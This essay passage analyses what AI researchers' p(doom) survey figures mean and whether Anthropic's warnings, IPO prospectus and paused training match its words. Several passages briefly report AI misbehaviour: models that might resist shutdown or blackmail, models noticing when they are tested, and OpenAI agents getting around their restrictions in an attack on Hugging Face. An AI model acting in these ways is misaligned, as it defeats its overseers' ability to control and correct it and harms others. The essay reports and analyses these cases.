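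Company spending is easier to interpret. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and that forecasters expected roughly twice as much in 2026. The firms risk bankruptcy if profits don't grow to match, so the spending is strong evidence that they expect AI to be very profitable. It is much weaker evidence about whether they think AI is safe, because a firm that saw a 10% chance of catastrophe might build just as many data centres if it expected its rivals to build theirs anyway.

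## What AI researchers' risk estimates mean, and how they live with them

An AI researcher can state a p(doom) without having had a settled estimate a minute earlier. In March 2023 a man in London who was worried about AI tried to estimate the danger with a friend. By his own account, written from memory, he said he really didn't know, because part of him expected everything to be fine and part of him expected disaster, and then he suggested 20%.

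A researcher might estimate the risk at 10% one day and 40% on another. A settled credence should stay roughly the same when the person is asked again a week later or in different words. If researchers' answers change more than that, it makes little sense to accuse them of failing to act on their estimates.

### Half say at least 10%

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at five leading conferences or in one leading journal. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

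AI researchers estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. When 1,321 researchers answered the same question in 2023, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

The means are well above the medians because some researchers gave very high answers. When AI Impacts pooled 1,489 answers to three versions of the latest question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The 2023 answers ranged from 0% to 100% (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026).

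The median doubled in little more than a year, but a few per cent of respondents changing their answers could have been enough to cause this. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and if nobody picks a figure between 5% and 10%, the median jumps from one to the other as soon as half the respondents say 10% or more. The mean, which doesn't jump in this way, rose by about two percentage points.

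The low response rate matters more. If researchers who would say at least 10% were twice as likely to reply as the others, only about 34% of everyone AI Impacts wrote to would give an answer that high, compared with 51% of those who replied. If they were half as likely to reply, the true share would be about 68%. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it drew on.

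*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a smaller survey. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 answered. He asked how far they agreed with nine statements, and the answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that its owners could control. They tended to agree that future AIs would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch off a badly behaved one, and that others overstated the danger. The other group expected advanced AI to behave more like an agent, with a drive to preserve itself.

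Safety researchers and academics disagreed especially sharply about whether we can always turn AIs off. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics' average agreement that we can was 2.9, while safety researchers' was 1.3. Only about ten safety researchers took part, though, and most came from a single fellowship programme.

Field also found that the least worried people knew least about the theory of AI safety, and he concludes that explaining its basic concepts would help. But people who find the subject unconvincing have little reason to study it, so their lack of worry may explain why they know less. His figures on this are also inconsistent. He writes that only 21% of respondents had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. His table should therefore put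 at least 79% under "never heard" or "only heard", but it gives 63%.

His survey does give a reason not to sort people into believers and sceptics. Seventy-seven per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. If everyone answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both. Someone who puts the danger at 5% can consistently think that it deserves serious work and that a colleague who says 50% is exaggerating.

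### What worries them most

In the summer of 2024, about half a year before the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers at University College London asked people who had written AI papers a much more open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The results are in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that *Nature* reported on in April 2026. The team wrote to 99,516 people. About 7.6% started the survey and 5.3% finished it, which left 4,260 usable responses, and 3,718 people answered the open question.

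Only 3.4% of the replies mentioned existential risk. The most common concerns were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and lost jobs (7.1%). About as many people worried about existential risk as about how current AI performs, such as when it states falsehoods confidently.

The 3.4% leaves out some replies that AI Impacts' question would have covered. O'Donovan and colleagues put worries about alignment and control (4.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) in separate categories. A reply could belong to up to three categories, so these three together cover between 4.0% and 8.4% of replies. That is still a small minority, but no single worry appeared in many more.

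Half of one group of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something comparable, while few in a similar group named it as their main worry. These results are compatible because the two questions measure different things. A researcher may think misinformation is certain to get worse, because she sees it every day, and think extinction has a one in ten chance. She can honestly name misinformation as her greatest worry and still consider extinction a serious risk.

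AI Impacts found the same pattern within its own sample. According to Portfolio, 83% of its respondents thought AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, while only 46% said the same about powerful AI with badly set goals. Many of those 46% would presumably have chosen something else if they could name only one worry.

The two results are therefore consistent. But a 10% chance of eight billion people dying amounts to 800 million expected deaths, and anyone who believed that figure and ranked dangers by expected deaths would name extinction straight away. People don't worry in proportion to expected deaths, and O'Donovan and colleagues questioned different people. Still, many researchers who answer 10% in a survey probably seldom think about that number otherwise.

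O'Donovan and colleagues also found that 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68% thought good outcomes from highly capable AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. This suggests that optimism can coexist with a substantial p(doom), since someone who gives catastrophe a 5% chance can still think things will probably turn out well.

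A researcher's risk estimate also doesn't show which policy they want. In the 2024 survey, 34% of respondents said a faster global pace of development would make them most optimistic, and the same share chose a slower one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. Opinion may have shifted between the two surveys, but their questions also differed.

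### The same danger in different words

O'Donovan and colleagues object to both AI Impacts' question and the attention its answers receive. They think asking for a probability treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also criticizes the wording for encouraging people to think of AI as an existential threat. Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, responds to critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, saying misunderstandings have led people to underrate the methods.

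Some of the best evidence about the wording comes from AI Impacts, which gave different versions of the question to different researchers in 2023. Depending on the version, between 41% and 51% put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment above 10%, IFLScience reported. When researchers instead had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, 38% gave the worst one at least 10%.

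Those differences are modest, but another is logically inconsistent. One version asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control AI, and its median was 10%. The general question had a median of 5%, although it covers that cause and every other, so its probability should be at least as high. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but many would presumably have given a different number if they had received the other version. Mentioning a loss of control probably made the danger easier to imagine.

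Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive are even more sensitive to how the question is framed. In the latest survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When they were asked when every occupation could be automated, their answer was 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys.

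The largest effect of this kind was among the general public. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies predictions about rare and distant events, asked people for their estimates of extinction risk both as percentages and as odds in the form "1 in X", with examples of rare events for comparison. The estimates given as odds were orders of magnitude lower. A drop from 1% to 1 in 100,000, for example, is three orders of magnitude, or a thousandfold.

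Percentages may lead people who mean "very unlikely" to answer 1%, because it looks like the smallest answer a normal person would give. The odds format also biases answers, because a list of freak accidents suggests that extinction is similarly unlikely, so the lower figures aren't necessarily the right ones. The difference matters when someone would act on the higher estimate but not the lower one. For example, a person who would buy a £500 flood barrier at a risk of 1% should not buy it at one in 100,000. We can't tell from such answers which number a person would use to make a decision.

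AI researchers work with small probabilities more often than most people, so the format of the question may sway them less. Asking them for odds instead of percentages would help test this. Until somebody does, a median of 10% is good evidence that researchers don't consider the risk negligible, but poor evidence that they believe it is 10% rather than 3%.

Estimates also differ because people have different events, dates and company in mind. The table compares four groups.

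| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, with no date | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | 10% |
| 59 leading figures in AI safety and related fields, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
| People at a public event on AI risk at Harvard | Extinction or severe disempowerment, with the word "unimpeded" added to the question | Between 40% and 60% |

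The people at Harvard had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, which probably explains much of their pessimism. Broad definitions can inflate even experts' estimates. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 risks from AI a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. But a financial loss of $100 billion counted as catastrophic, and a single hurricane can cost more than that.

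Journalists sometimes change the period a risk estimate covers without noticing. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that there was a more than 10% chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade. The summary above the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed this to "this decade", which had only three or four years left. The same probability over that shorter period makes the risk in each year two or three times as high.

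Other researchers' figures are further apart than they look. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives one estimate of more than 10% in a decade, another of about 50% with no date, and a third of 70% within three years if governments neither regulate AI nor slow it down. If the risk is the same every year, the first works out at about 1% a year and the third at about 33%. The second can't be converted to a yearly figure because it has no date.

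People may also repeat a number because it is familiar. The paper on language models asked 241 of them AI Impacts' question, and their answers clustered near 10%. It concludes that the models were probably echoing published polls, among other things. Researchers who have seen those polls may do the same. In September 2026 Hinton, whose independent impression differed from his all-things-considered estimate, called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" and said that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. A person can accept a number as reasonable without having reached it, or anything close to it, by their own reasoning.

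### A number that depends on what people do

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about science and AI, objects to p(doom) for a different reason. He argues that a single number hides how much the outcome depends on people's choices. Someone forecasting an AI disaster has to guess what companies and governments will do, and they may act differently after hearing the forecast. A weather forecaster can ignore how the public will respond to a storm, because the response won't change the storm's path.

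Suppose two researchers agree that AI would cause a catastrophe with probability 2% if governments made companies test it carefully, and 40% if the companies raced one another. Ann thinks careful testing has a 90% chance of happening, and Ben thinks it has a 10% chance. Their overall estimates are

Ann: 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40% = 5.8%

Ben: 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 40% = 36.2%

Ann and Ben agree completely about AI but disagree about politics, though a journalist would call Ann relaxed about AI and Ben a pessimist. Both would gain from pressing governments to require testing. If a race were otherwise certain and this pressure made caution certain instead, the risk would fall by 38 percentage points.

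The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave separate estimates for two futures. Eighteen risks passed 10% if the world carried on as usual, but only five did if people took practical steps to reduce the risks. The 70% estimate also came with a condition about regulation, and quoting it without that condition changes its meaning.

Defenders of p(doom) can answer that forecasters routinely estimate things that depend on human choices, such as next year's road deaths. Averaging over those choices is right for someone who can't influence them. Ben's pension will be useless after a catastrophe whoever was to blame, so he should plan it around 36.2%. But a minister deciding whether to require testing needs the 2% and the 40% rather than their average. Nielsen's objection is therefore strongest when the people asking for the number could change it.

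### When the gut lags behind

A researcher may estimate a risk carefully and still not feel it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has written that he takes the danger from AI seriously in his stated estimates, but that it feels abstract to him until he sees AI do something impressive. He can therefore predict that he will become more worried as AI improves, even if it improves no faster than he expected.

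A person whose credences are consistent can't expect to raise them. Suppose a researcher puts the risk at 10% today. She thinks there is a 60% chance that within three years AI will be doing most of her job, and that seeing this would move her to 15%. If she doesn't see it, her estimate has to fall to some figure *x*, so that the two possibilities average out to what she believes now:

0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × *x* = 10%

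This gives *x* = 2.5%. If she would stay at 10% in that case, her estimate today should already be 13%. The same reasoning limits how often alarm can be justified. Someone whose estimate is 10% can give herself at most a 20% chance of one day reaching 50%, since a greater chance would mean her estimate should already be above 10%.

This rule doesn't hold for gut feelings, so the gap is a useful test. If a researcher expected a breakthrough, said 10%, and then says 25% when it arrives on schedule, she probably wasn't acting on her earlier number. The rise in AI Impacts' median doesn't show that researchers did this. Different people answered in the two years, and the typical forecast for machines able to do every task had moved from 2047 to 2042, which suggests that progress had surprised researchers, and surprise is a good reason to revise an estimate.

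A writer for The Point describes how his emotions caught up with what he had read about AI risk. He had read several books on the danger but treated them as intellectual exercises, separate from his other beliefs. Then a friend told him on the phone that there was roughly a 10% chance of human extinction within a decade, and his stomach tightened. The friend's judgement was some new evidence, because the friend knew people in AI companies and had often been right before. But the writer had felt nothing similar when he read about the same scenarios in the books.

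Feelings can also change while the estimate stays the same. In 2021 a machine learning PhD student told an acquaintance at a dinner in London that he was miserable because he thought AI would actually kill him. A year later he had given up the PhD and felt much better, though he still thought AI would probably kill him.

Carlsmith feels calm despite estimating a serious risk, whereas people on Gendler's glass walkway tremble despite believing they are safe. His calm is no better a guide to his beliefs than their trembling is to theirs. Feelings may still determine what people do, especially with decisions such as pensions, where the easiest course is to change nothing.

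### Pensions

Some people who expect an AI catastrophe say they have stopped saving for old age or, like the friend in The Point, are thinking about it. In the summer of 2022, a researcher working on AI alignment (the problem of making AI do what people intend) told another guest at a London party that nobody at his workplace paid more than the minimum into a pension, because they all doubted they would need it. Both stories are anecdotes, and the second relies on that guest's memory of what the researcher said about his colleagues. Nobody seems to have surveyed AI researchers about both their risk estimates and their savings.

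It is tempting to treat a pension as a test of sincerity, so that anyone who says 30% and keeps paying in must not mean it. The arithmetic doesn't support this. Suppose a researcher gives a 30% chance to a catastrophe before she retires, and her employer adds a pound for every pound she saves. If she pays in £100, there is a 70% chance that she will have £200 to spend in retirement, and a 30% chance that she will have nothing. Her expected return is

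0.7 × £200 = £140

or 1.4 times what she paid. The table gives the expected return on £1 for other risks and other employers. It leaves out investment growth.

| Chance of a catastrophe before she retires | Employer matches in full | Employer adds half | Employer adds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | £1.80 | £1.35 | £0.90 |
| **30%** | £1.40 | £1.05 | £0.70 |
| **60%** | £0.80 | £0.60 | £0.40 |

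If her employer fully matches her contributions, she gets back more than she pays in, on average, as long as the risk is below 50%. Even without matching, growth may justify saving. If she retires in 25 years, a 30% risk spread evenly over that time is equivalent to losing about 1.4% of her money each year. That would reduce an annual return of 4% above inflation to about 2.5%. People have kept saving while paying fund managers similar annual fees.

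So most people who sincerely say 30% should carry on saving, and continued saving has a likelihood ratio close to 1. It would be stronger evidence against the sincerity of someone who claimed to be nearly certain of doom. Field mentions Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%. If that catastrophe were due before retirement, a fully matched pound would return two pence on average. Deliberately increasing contributions would be hard to reconcile with such a view, though failing to cancel them might only reflect laziness.

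Stopping pension contributions is also ambiguous evidence of what someone believes. The friend in The Point gave a 10% risk over ten years. If the same risk continued for the 40 years until he retired, he would still have about a 66% chance of reaching retirement, and each pound he saved with a full employer match would return £1.31 on average. His estimate alone doesn't justify giving up a fully matched pension. He may have no employer willing to match his savings, he may want the money for his work now, or he may fear that the risk is higher than 10%.

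A researcher who stops paying into a pension might be acting partly on optimism about AI. If she gives a 30% chance to catastrophe and another 30% to AI making everyone so rich that savings hardly matter, she has only a 40% chance of needing the pension. A pound that her employer doubles is then worth 80 pence to her on average, so she should stop paying in. Without the optimistic scenario, her chance of needing the pension would be 70% and the same pound would be worth £1.40, so she should start again.

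### Jobs and children

Changing career is usually a larger sacrifice. The friend in The Point dropped out of a medical degree to work on AI and pandemic prevention. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the two companies of gambling with people's lives.

Others who fear the same thing have stayed. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the risk of extinction at 10% or more, which he considers absurdly high. He says he would leave if he didn't believe that his work directly reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish, however, left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. Palisade Research, a non-profit, interviewed both as part of a series. It admits that the interviewees, whom it found through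 its own contacts, aren't representative.

These people disagree mainly about what would help. Whether changing jobs passes the action threshold depends heavily on how much of the risk one person can remove. Suppose a researcher could remove a millionth of a 10% risk to eight billion people. She would save 800 lives on average. If the risk were 1%, she would save 80, which is still far more than most people save in a career. But if she thought her work made no difference, she would expect to save nobody at either figure. An observer who sees her change jobs can infer that she takes the danger seriously and thinks she can reduce it, but not whether her p(doom) is 1% or 10%.

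A researcher's job can also shape her risk estimate. Someone who joins a safety team because she is worried will work with people who are at least as worried, and may come to put the risk at 30% partly because they do. She will also find it awkward to change her mind, since she would have to admit that she might have been more useful elsewhere. A career in AI safety is therefore better evidence of what a researcher believed when she chose it than of whether she would reach the same estimate today.

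Decisions about children are even harder to interpret. Suppose a couple give a 30% chance to a catastrophe within 25 years and put off having a child. They may doubt that it is right to have one, or they may want to wait a few years to see how AI develops. Waiting also carries a risk, because they may later be unable to conceive. Another couple with the same estimate could reason that a child would have a 70% chance of growing up, and that this is well worth having. For much of history parents faced worse odds, since something like half of all children died before adulthood. They still had children, but that doesn't show they thought their children were safe.

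## AI companies and officials: what they say about the risk and what they do

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has put the chance that AI will turn out really badly at 25%. In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). A researcher who puts the risk at 30% and keeps paying into a pension endangers nobody by doing so, but Amodei is helping to build the technology he fears, so people have more reason to ask whether he means what he says.

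"Really badly" could cover much more than extinction. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with "some fixed, random probability of disaster". He thinks the risk depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it, and that the right choices could make it very small. So his 25% seems to be an average over careful and careless futures, like the figures Ann and Ben gave.

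A company also has no single credence, since Amodei, his safety researchers and the lawyers who draft his company's share documents may disagree. An observer can only compare what they say with what the company does.

| 2026 | What Amodei or Anthropic said | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|
| **January and February** | Superhuman AI is a "real danger" to civilisation. | It dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. |
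| **June** | The world should have the option to slow or pause AI development. | It filed confidential papers for a sale of shares. |
| **September** | Companies must improve their models more slowly. | It promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. |
| **November** | The law should impose a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next. | It sold shares, delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and adopted a 14-day wait. |

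Critics say the warnings are advertising. Anthropic says that it fears AI but is in a race, and that it would achieve little by stopping while its competitors continued. The people who run AI companies also stand to become very rich, which could affect their conduct whatever they believe. Some executives and officials who don't expect a catastrophe may still take precautions against one if those precautions require little of them.

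### Whether the warnings are advertising

The State of AI, a little-known news site, argues that for five years Anthropic could talk about existential risk while giving up almost nothing, and that doing so set its product apart. A company that says its product could end the world implies that the product is powerful, and customers may prefer to buy it from people who seem careful. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported Amodei's January warning, which he made in a 38-page essay that Quartz read partly as a "positioning statement". When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

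If fear sold AI, though, other companies would presumably use it too. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about the arrival of human-level AI. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia has perhaps gained more from AI than any other, compared AI to a microwave oven. Jeff Bezos of Amazon has called the fear of an AI overlord overhyped.

The timing of Sam Altman's statements also fits badly with the claim that AI executives use fear to sell AI. If Altman, the head of OpenAI, were doing this, his warnings should have become more alarming once he had a product to sell. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed and when he had no AI product to advertise, he wrote that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In November 2023, a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct.

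A small company may gain more from warning about AI risk than Microsoft would, because it has to attract researchers who could work anywhere. Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice. That gives him a motive to issue warnings, but warnings attract these researchers only because they care about safety. Advertising therefore can't easily explain the warnings of everyone at the company.

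### What Anthropic told investors

If the warnings were only advertising, we would expect Anthropic to have dropped them when talking to people they might put off. A company that sells shares in the United States has to publish a prospectus describing its business and its risks, and investors can sue over false statements or important omissions. In September 2026, before anyone outside Anthropic had seen its prospectus, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) called "we might cause the end of civilization" a "doozy of a risk factor".

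Anthropic wrote in its IPO filing that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models might resist shutdown or resort to blackmail, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The risks fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages. SpaceX, which also owns an AI developer, devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

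Listing extinction as a risk in a prospectus is only weak evidence against the simplest version of the advertising explanation, because a company runs a greater legal risk by omitting a danger than by including it. Suppose 95% of AI companies that sincerely feared extinction would list it, and 80% of those that privately found the idea absurd would also list it on their lawyers' advice. An observer who thought there was a 50% chance that a company's fear was sincere should then raise that estimate to only 54% after finding extinction in its prospectus.

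The wording is also milder than some of what Anthropic's staff say in public. The State of AI reports that Evan Hubinger, the safety researcher who gave a figure above 10%, wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi, a blogger who follows AI safety, complains that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as a routine problem. He thinks the company played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

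The warnings that reporters quote from the prospectus contain no probability. Someone who put the risk at 25% and someone who put it at one in 10,000 could both write "could pose existential risks," so the phrase cannot contradict Amodei's figure. A number would have been much better evidence of what the company believes, because Anthropic would have had to defend it to investors.

Some narrower admissions are more informative. Anthropic told investors that its models may notice when it is testing them, and that this creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Anthropic markets itself on safety, so it had a reason not to admit this. It also warned that its positions on safety and regulation could bring "political backlash", according to Goel's *Inside Anthropic's mega $64 billion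 IPO*. Positions that the company expected to provoke such a backlash would be a poor choice if they were only marketing.

thezvi finds a harder conflict in the business plan. On his reading, Anthropic tells investors that it intends to use AI to build better AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it does not. Amodei tells the public that full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human involved, would be "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company". The two statements are compatible if people stay in charge of the process. But the prospectus also concedes that progress could outrun the company's ability to evaluate and safeguard new models, so investors and the public both have reason to ask how Anthropic would know when to stop.

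### What one company's exit would change

Anthropic defends its continued AI development by pointing to what would happen if it stopped. In a June 2026 report, it supported creating a way to slow or temporarily halt AI development. *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026) covered this alongside the company's plans to sell shares. According to a summary from Fudan University, Anthropic also argued in its report that a pause by a single laboratory would accomplish much less than a joint one.

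Suppose a company puts the risk of human extinction at 25% and thinks that closing would lower it to 24.5%. Even that half-point reduction would prevent 40 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion, so a company that believed these estimates would need a very good reason to stay open.

If rivals would soon replace whatever an AI company adds to the danger, they would presumably also replace most of what it adds to the benefits. A company might justify staying in the field by citing those benefits, such as Amodei's view that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. But if it accounts for its rivals when estimating the harm of staying, it also has to account for them when estimating the benefit.

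A better defence is that leaving would raise the risk. Amodei says Anthropic's founders thought they could make AI safer overall than it would be without them, by publishing safety research and setting an example that others would have to follow. He calls this a "Race to the Top". He also accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field. The table shows how the decision depends on the balance between these two effects.

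| Risk the company adds by speeding up the race | Risk it removes by research and example | Risk if it leaves | Effect of leaving on expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 point** | 0.5 points | 24.5% | 40 million fewer |
| **1 point** | 1.5 points | 25.5% | 40 million more |

A company that put the risk at 5% would stay or leave in exactly the same cases as one that put it at 25%, if both expected the same changes in risk. So Anthropic's decision to carry on can't show whether Amodei's real figure is 25% or 5%. It suggests only that he thinks his company does more good than harm, or that he has other reasons to stay. Whether the company does more good than harm depends on how large its good influence is, which nobody can measure and which its own staff are likely to overestimate.

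Some evidence suggests that Anthropic does influence other AI companies. In September 2026, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, to giving independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Anthropic could not have set this example if it had closed in protest.

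However, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi says that neither company has fully kept the promise, partly because evaluators with an employee's access would see trade secrets. He also thinks Anthropic's idea of the top is still far too low. If so, getting others to copy it does little to make up for a faster race. Amodei admits in a footnote that the strategy works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead, so it gives Anthropic a reason to stay in the race but a weaker reason to be first.

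Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, backed Amodei's September essay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article, reports that Google then released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic can say this proves that rivals won't stop, though a critic can answer that Anthropic's example did not slow Google down.

### The pledge to pause

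People can test a company's sincerity by looking at promises it made before it knew what keeping them would require. Anthropic's original safety policy implied that the company would pause if its models became dangerous faster than it could make them safe. Employees told one critic that the policy "binds them to a mast", according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter article. But the policy also let Anthropic revise its commitments if other developers declined to match them.

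In February 2026 Anthropic removed the pledge. According to Memorandum, the company would now consider a pause only if it was both leading the field and facing a material risk of catastrophe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that the world would not be safer if Anthropic paused while less careful laboratories continued. Memorandum comments that participants in every arms race have reasoned this way.

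The old escape clause helps Anthropic's case a little, because it shows that the company was concerned about rivals from the beginning and did not invent that concern when the promise became hard to keep. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* observes that each weakening of the policy came at a higher valuation, which suggests that money was the reason. But competition grew along with the valuations, so the pattern would look the same if Anthropic had weakened the policy because of its rivals.

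An earlier change to the policy is harder to blame on competition. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced some of the policy's numerical limits with vaguer ones, and SaferAI, an organisation that grades developers' risk management, cut the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9. Competition gives a company a reason to keep going after it passes a limit, but much less reason to make the limit vague. Vague limits also make it harder for outsiders to notice when a company has passed them. Anthropic may have found that its numbers measured the danger badly, but it could then have published better ones.

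Amodei has since made another promise, writing that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Nobody outside the company can check whether that condition has been met. thezvi sees no explanation of how Amodei would find out if he were wrong.

### Fortunes and longer lives

Amodei and his six co-founders together own about 10% of Anthropic, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offering price, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). People with so much to gain may find it easy to believe that their company makes the world safer. Overestimating their own influence by a percentage point would be enough, as in the bottom row of the table, even if they were honest about the danger.

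Goel reports that the founders keep just over half the votes. This means outside investors can't force them to go faster, so the founders can't blame shareholders for what they do next.

The number of shares Anthropic's founders sold is weak evidence of whether they fear a catastrophe. Anthropic (2026) announced that existing holders would sell 23,648,646 shares, and WGCU identifies the sellers as the seven founders. At $83 a share, they received almost $2 billion, or a little over 1% of what their holdings were worth. That is about $280 million per founder on average. Even someone certain of doom would struggle to spend that much in time, so fearing a catastrophe would give the founders little reason to sell more.

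Self-interest could also lead someone to accept a risk that he sincerely reports. Suppose an executive expects to live another 40 years without advanced AI. He thinks AI has a 25% chance of killing him soon, and that otherwise it will cure enough diseases to give him 100 more years. His expected remaining lifespan with AI is 0.75 × 100, or 75 years, so if he cared only about himself, he would build it at any risk below 60%, even though everyone else would bear the risk too.

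Amodei writes that he feels the urgency of new cures personally. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated 50 years ago. But he argues from the benefits to everybody, and a person can want cures both for himself and for other people.

### Steps that cost something

In November 2026, Anthropic took the precautions that set it back most. It postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January, and stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it gets better at detecting misuse. Amodei called the delay "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of it.

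La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company says no security incident prompted the delay. That makes the delay better evidence of concern about future models than a pause after an accident would be, because almost any business would pause after an accident.

Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to a Reuters report that Parekh (2026) relays in *AI*. They may have risen for other reasons, but a step that raises a company's value is not much of a sacrifice. Amodei announced the step 11 days after trading began, too late to lower the price of the offering. He describes these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

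OpenAI's record is more ambiguous. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reported that OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026 after poor results in safety evaluations. OpenAI has also said that it paused some training in August and again in September. Those pauses followed incidents in which its AI agents got around their restrictions, including the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Lost sales and idle computers are expensive, so OpenAI is unlikely to have made these decisions merely as advertising. But they may not reflect concern about extinction, since executives without that concern would also hesitate to sell a product that hacks other companies.

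Elon Musk, who runs the company behind the AI model Grok, endorsed Amodei's September essay. He then said that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. That would make it harder for criminals to misuse a model but, unlike slowing research, would not help prevent a company from losing control of one in its own laboratory.

Ordinary budgets may show whether a company acts on its stated view of the risk better than pauses do, because a company can spend more on safety and still compete. Anthropic said that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026. If it doubled that share, the computing power left for everything else would fall from 94% to 88%. If progress depended on computing power alone, a year's work would then take about 25 days longer, which is less than the delay Anthropic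 later accepted.

Competition from rivals therefore doesn't fully explain why the figure was so low. But safety research may depend more on good ideas and skilled people than on computing power. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff into safety and security work and plans to move more than 100 in total. That would be about 2% of its workforce, although the group includes leaders from the teams that make its models more capable.

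### Asking for rules that bind everyone

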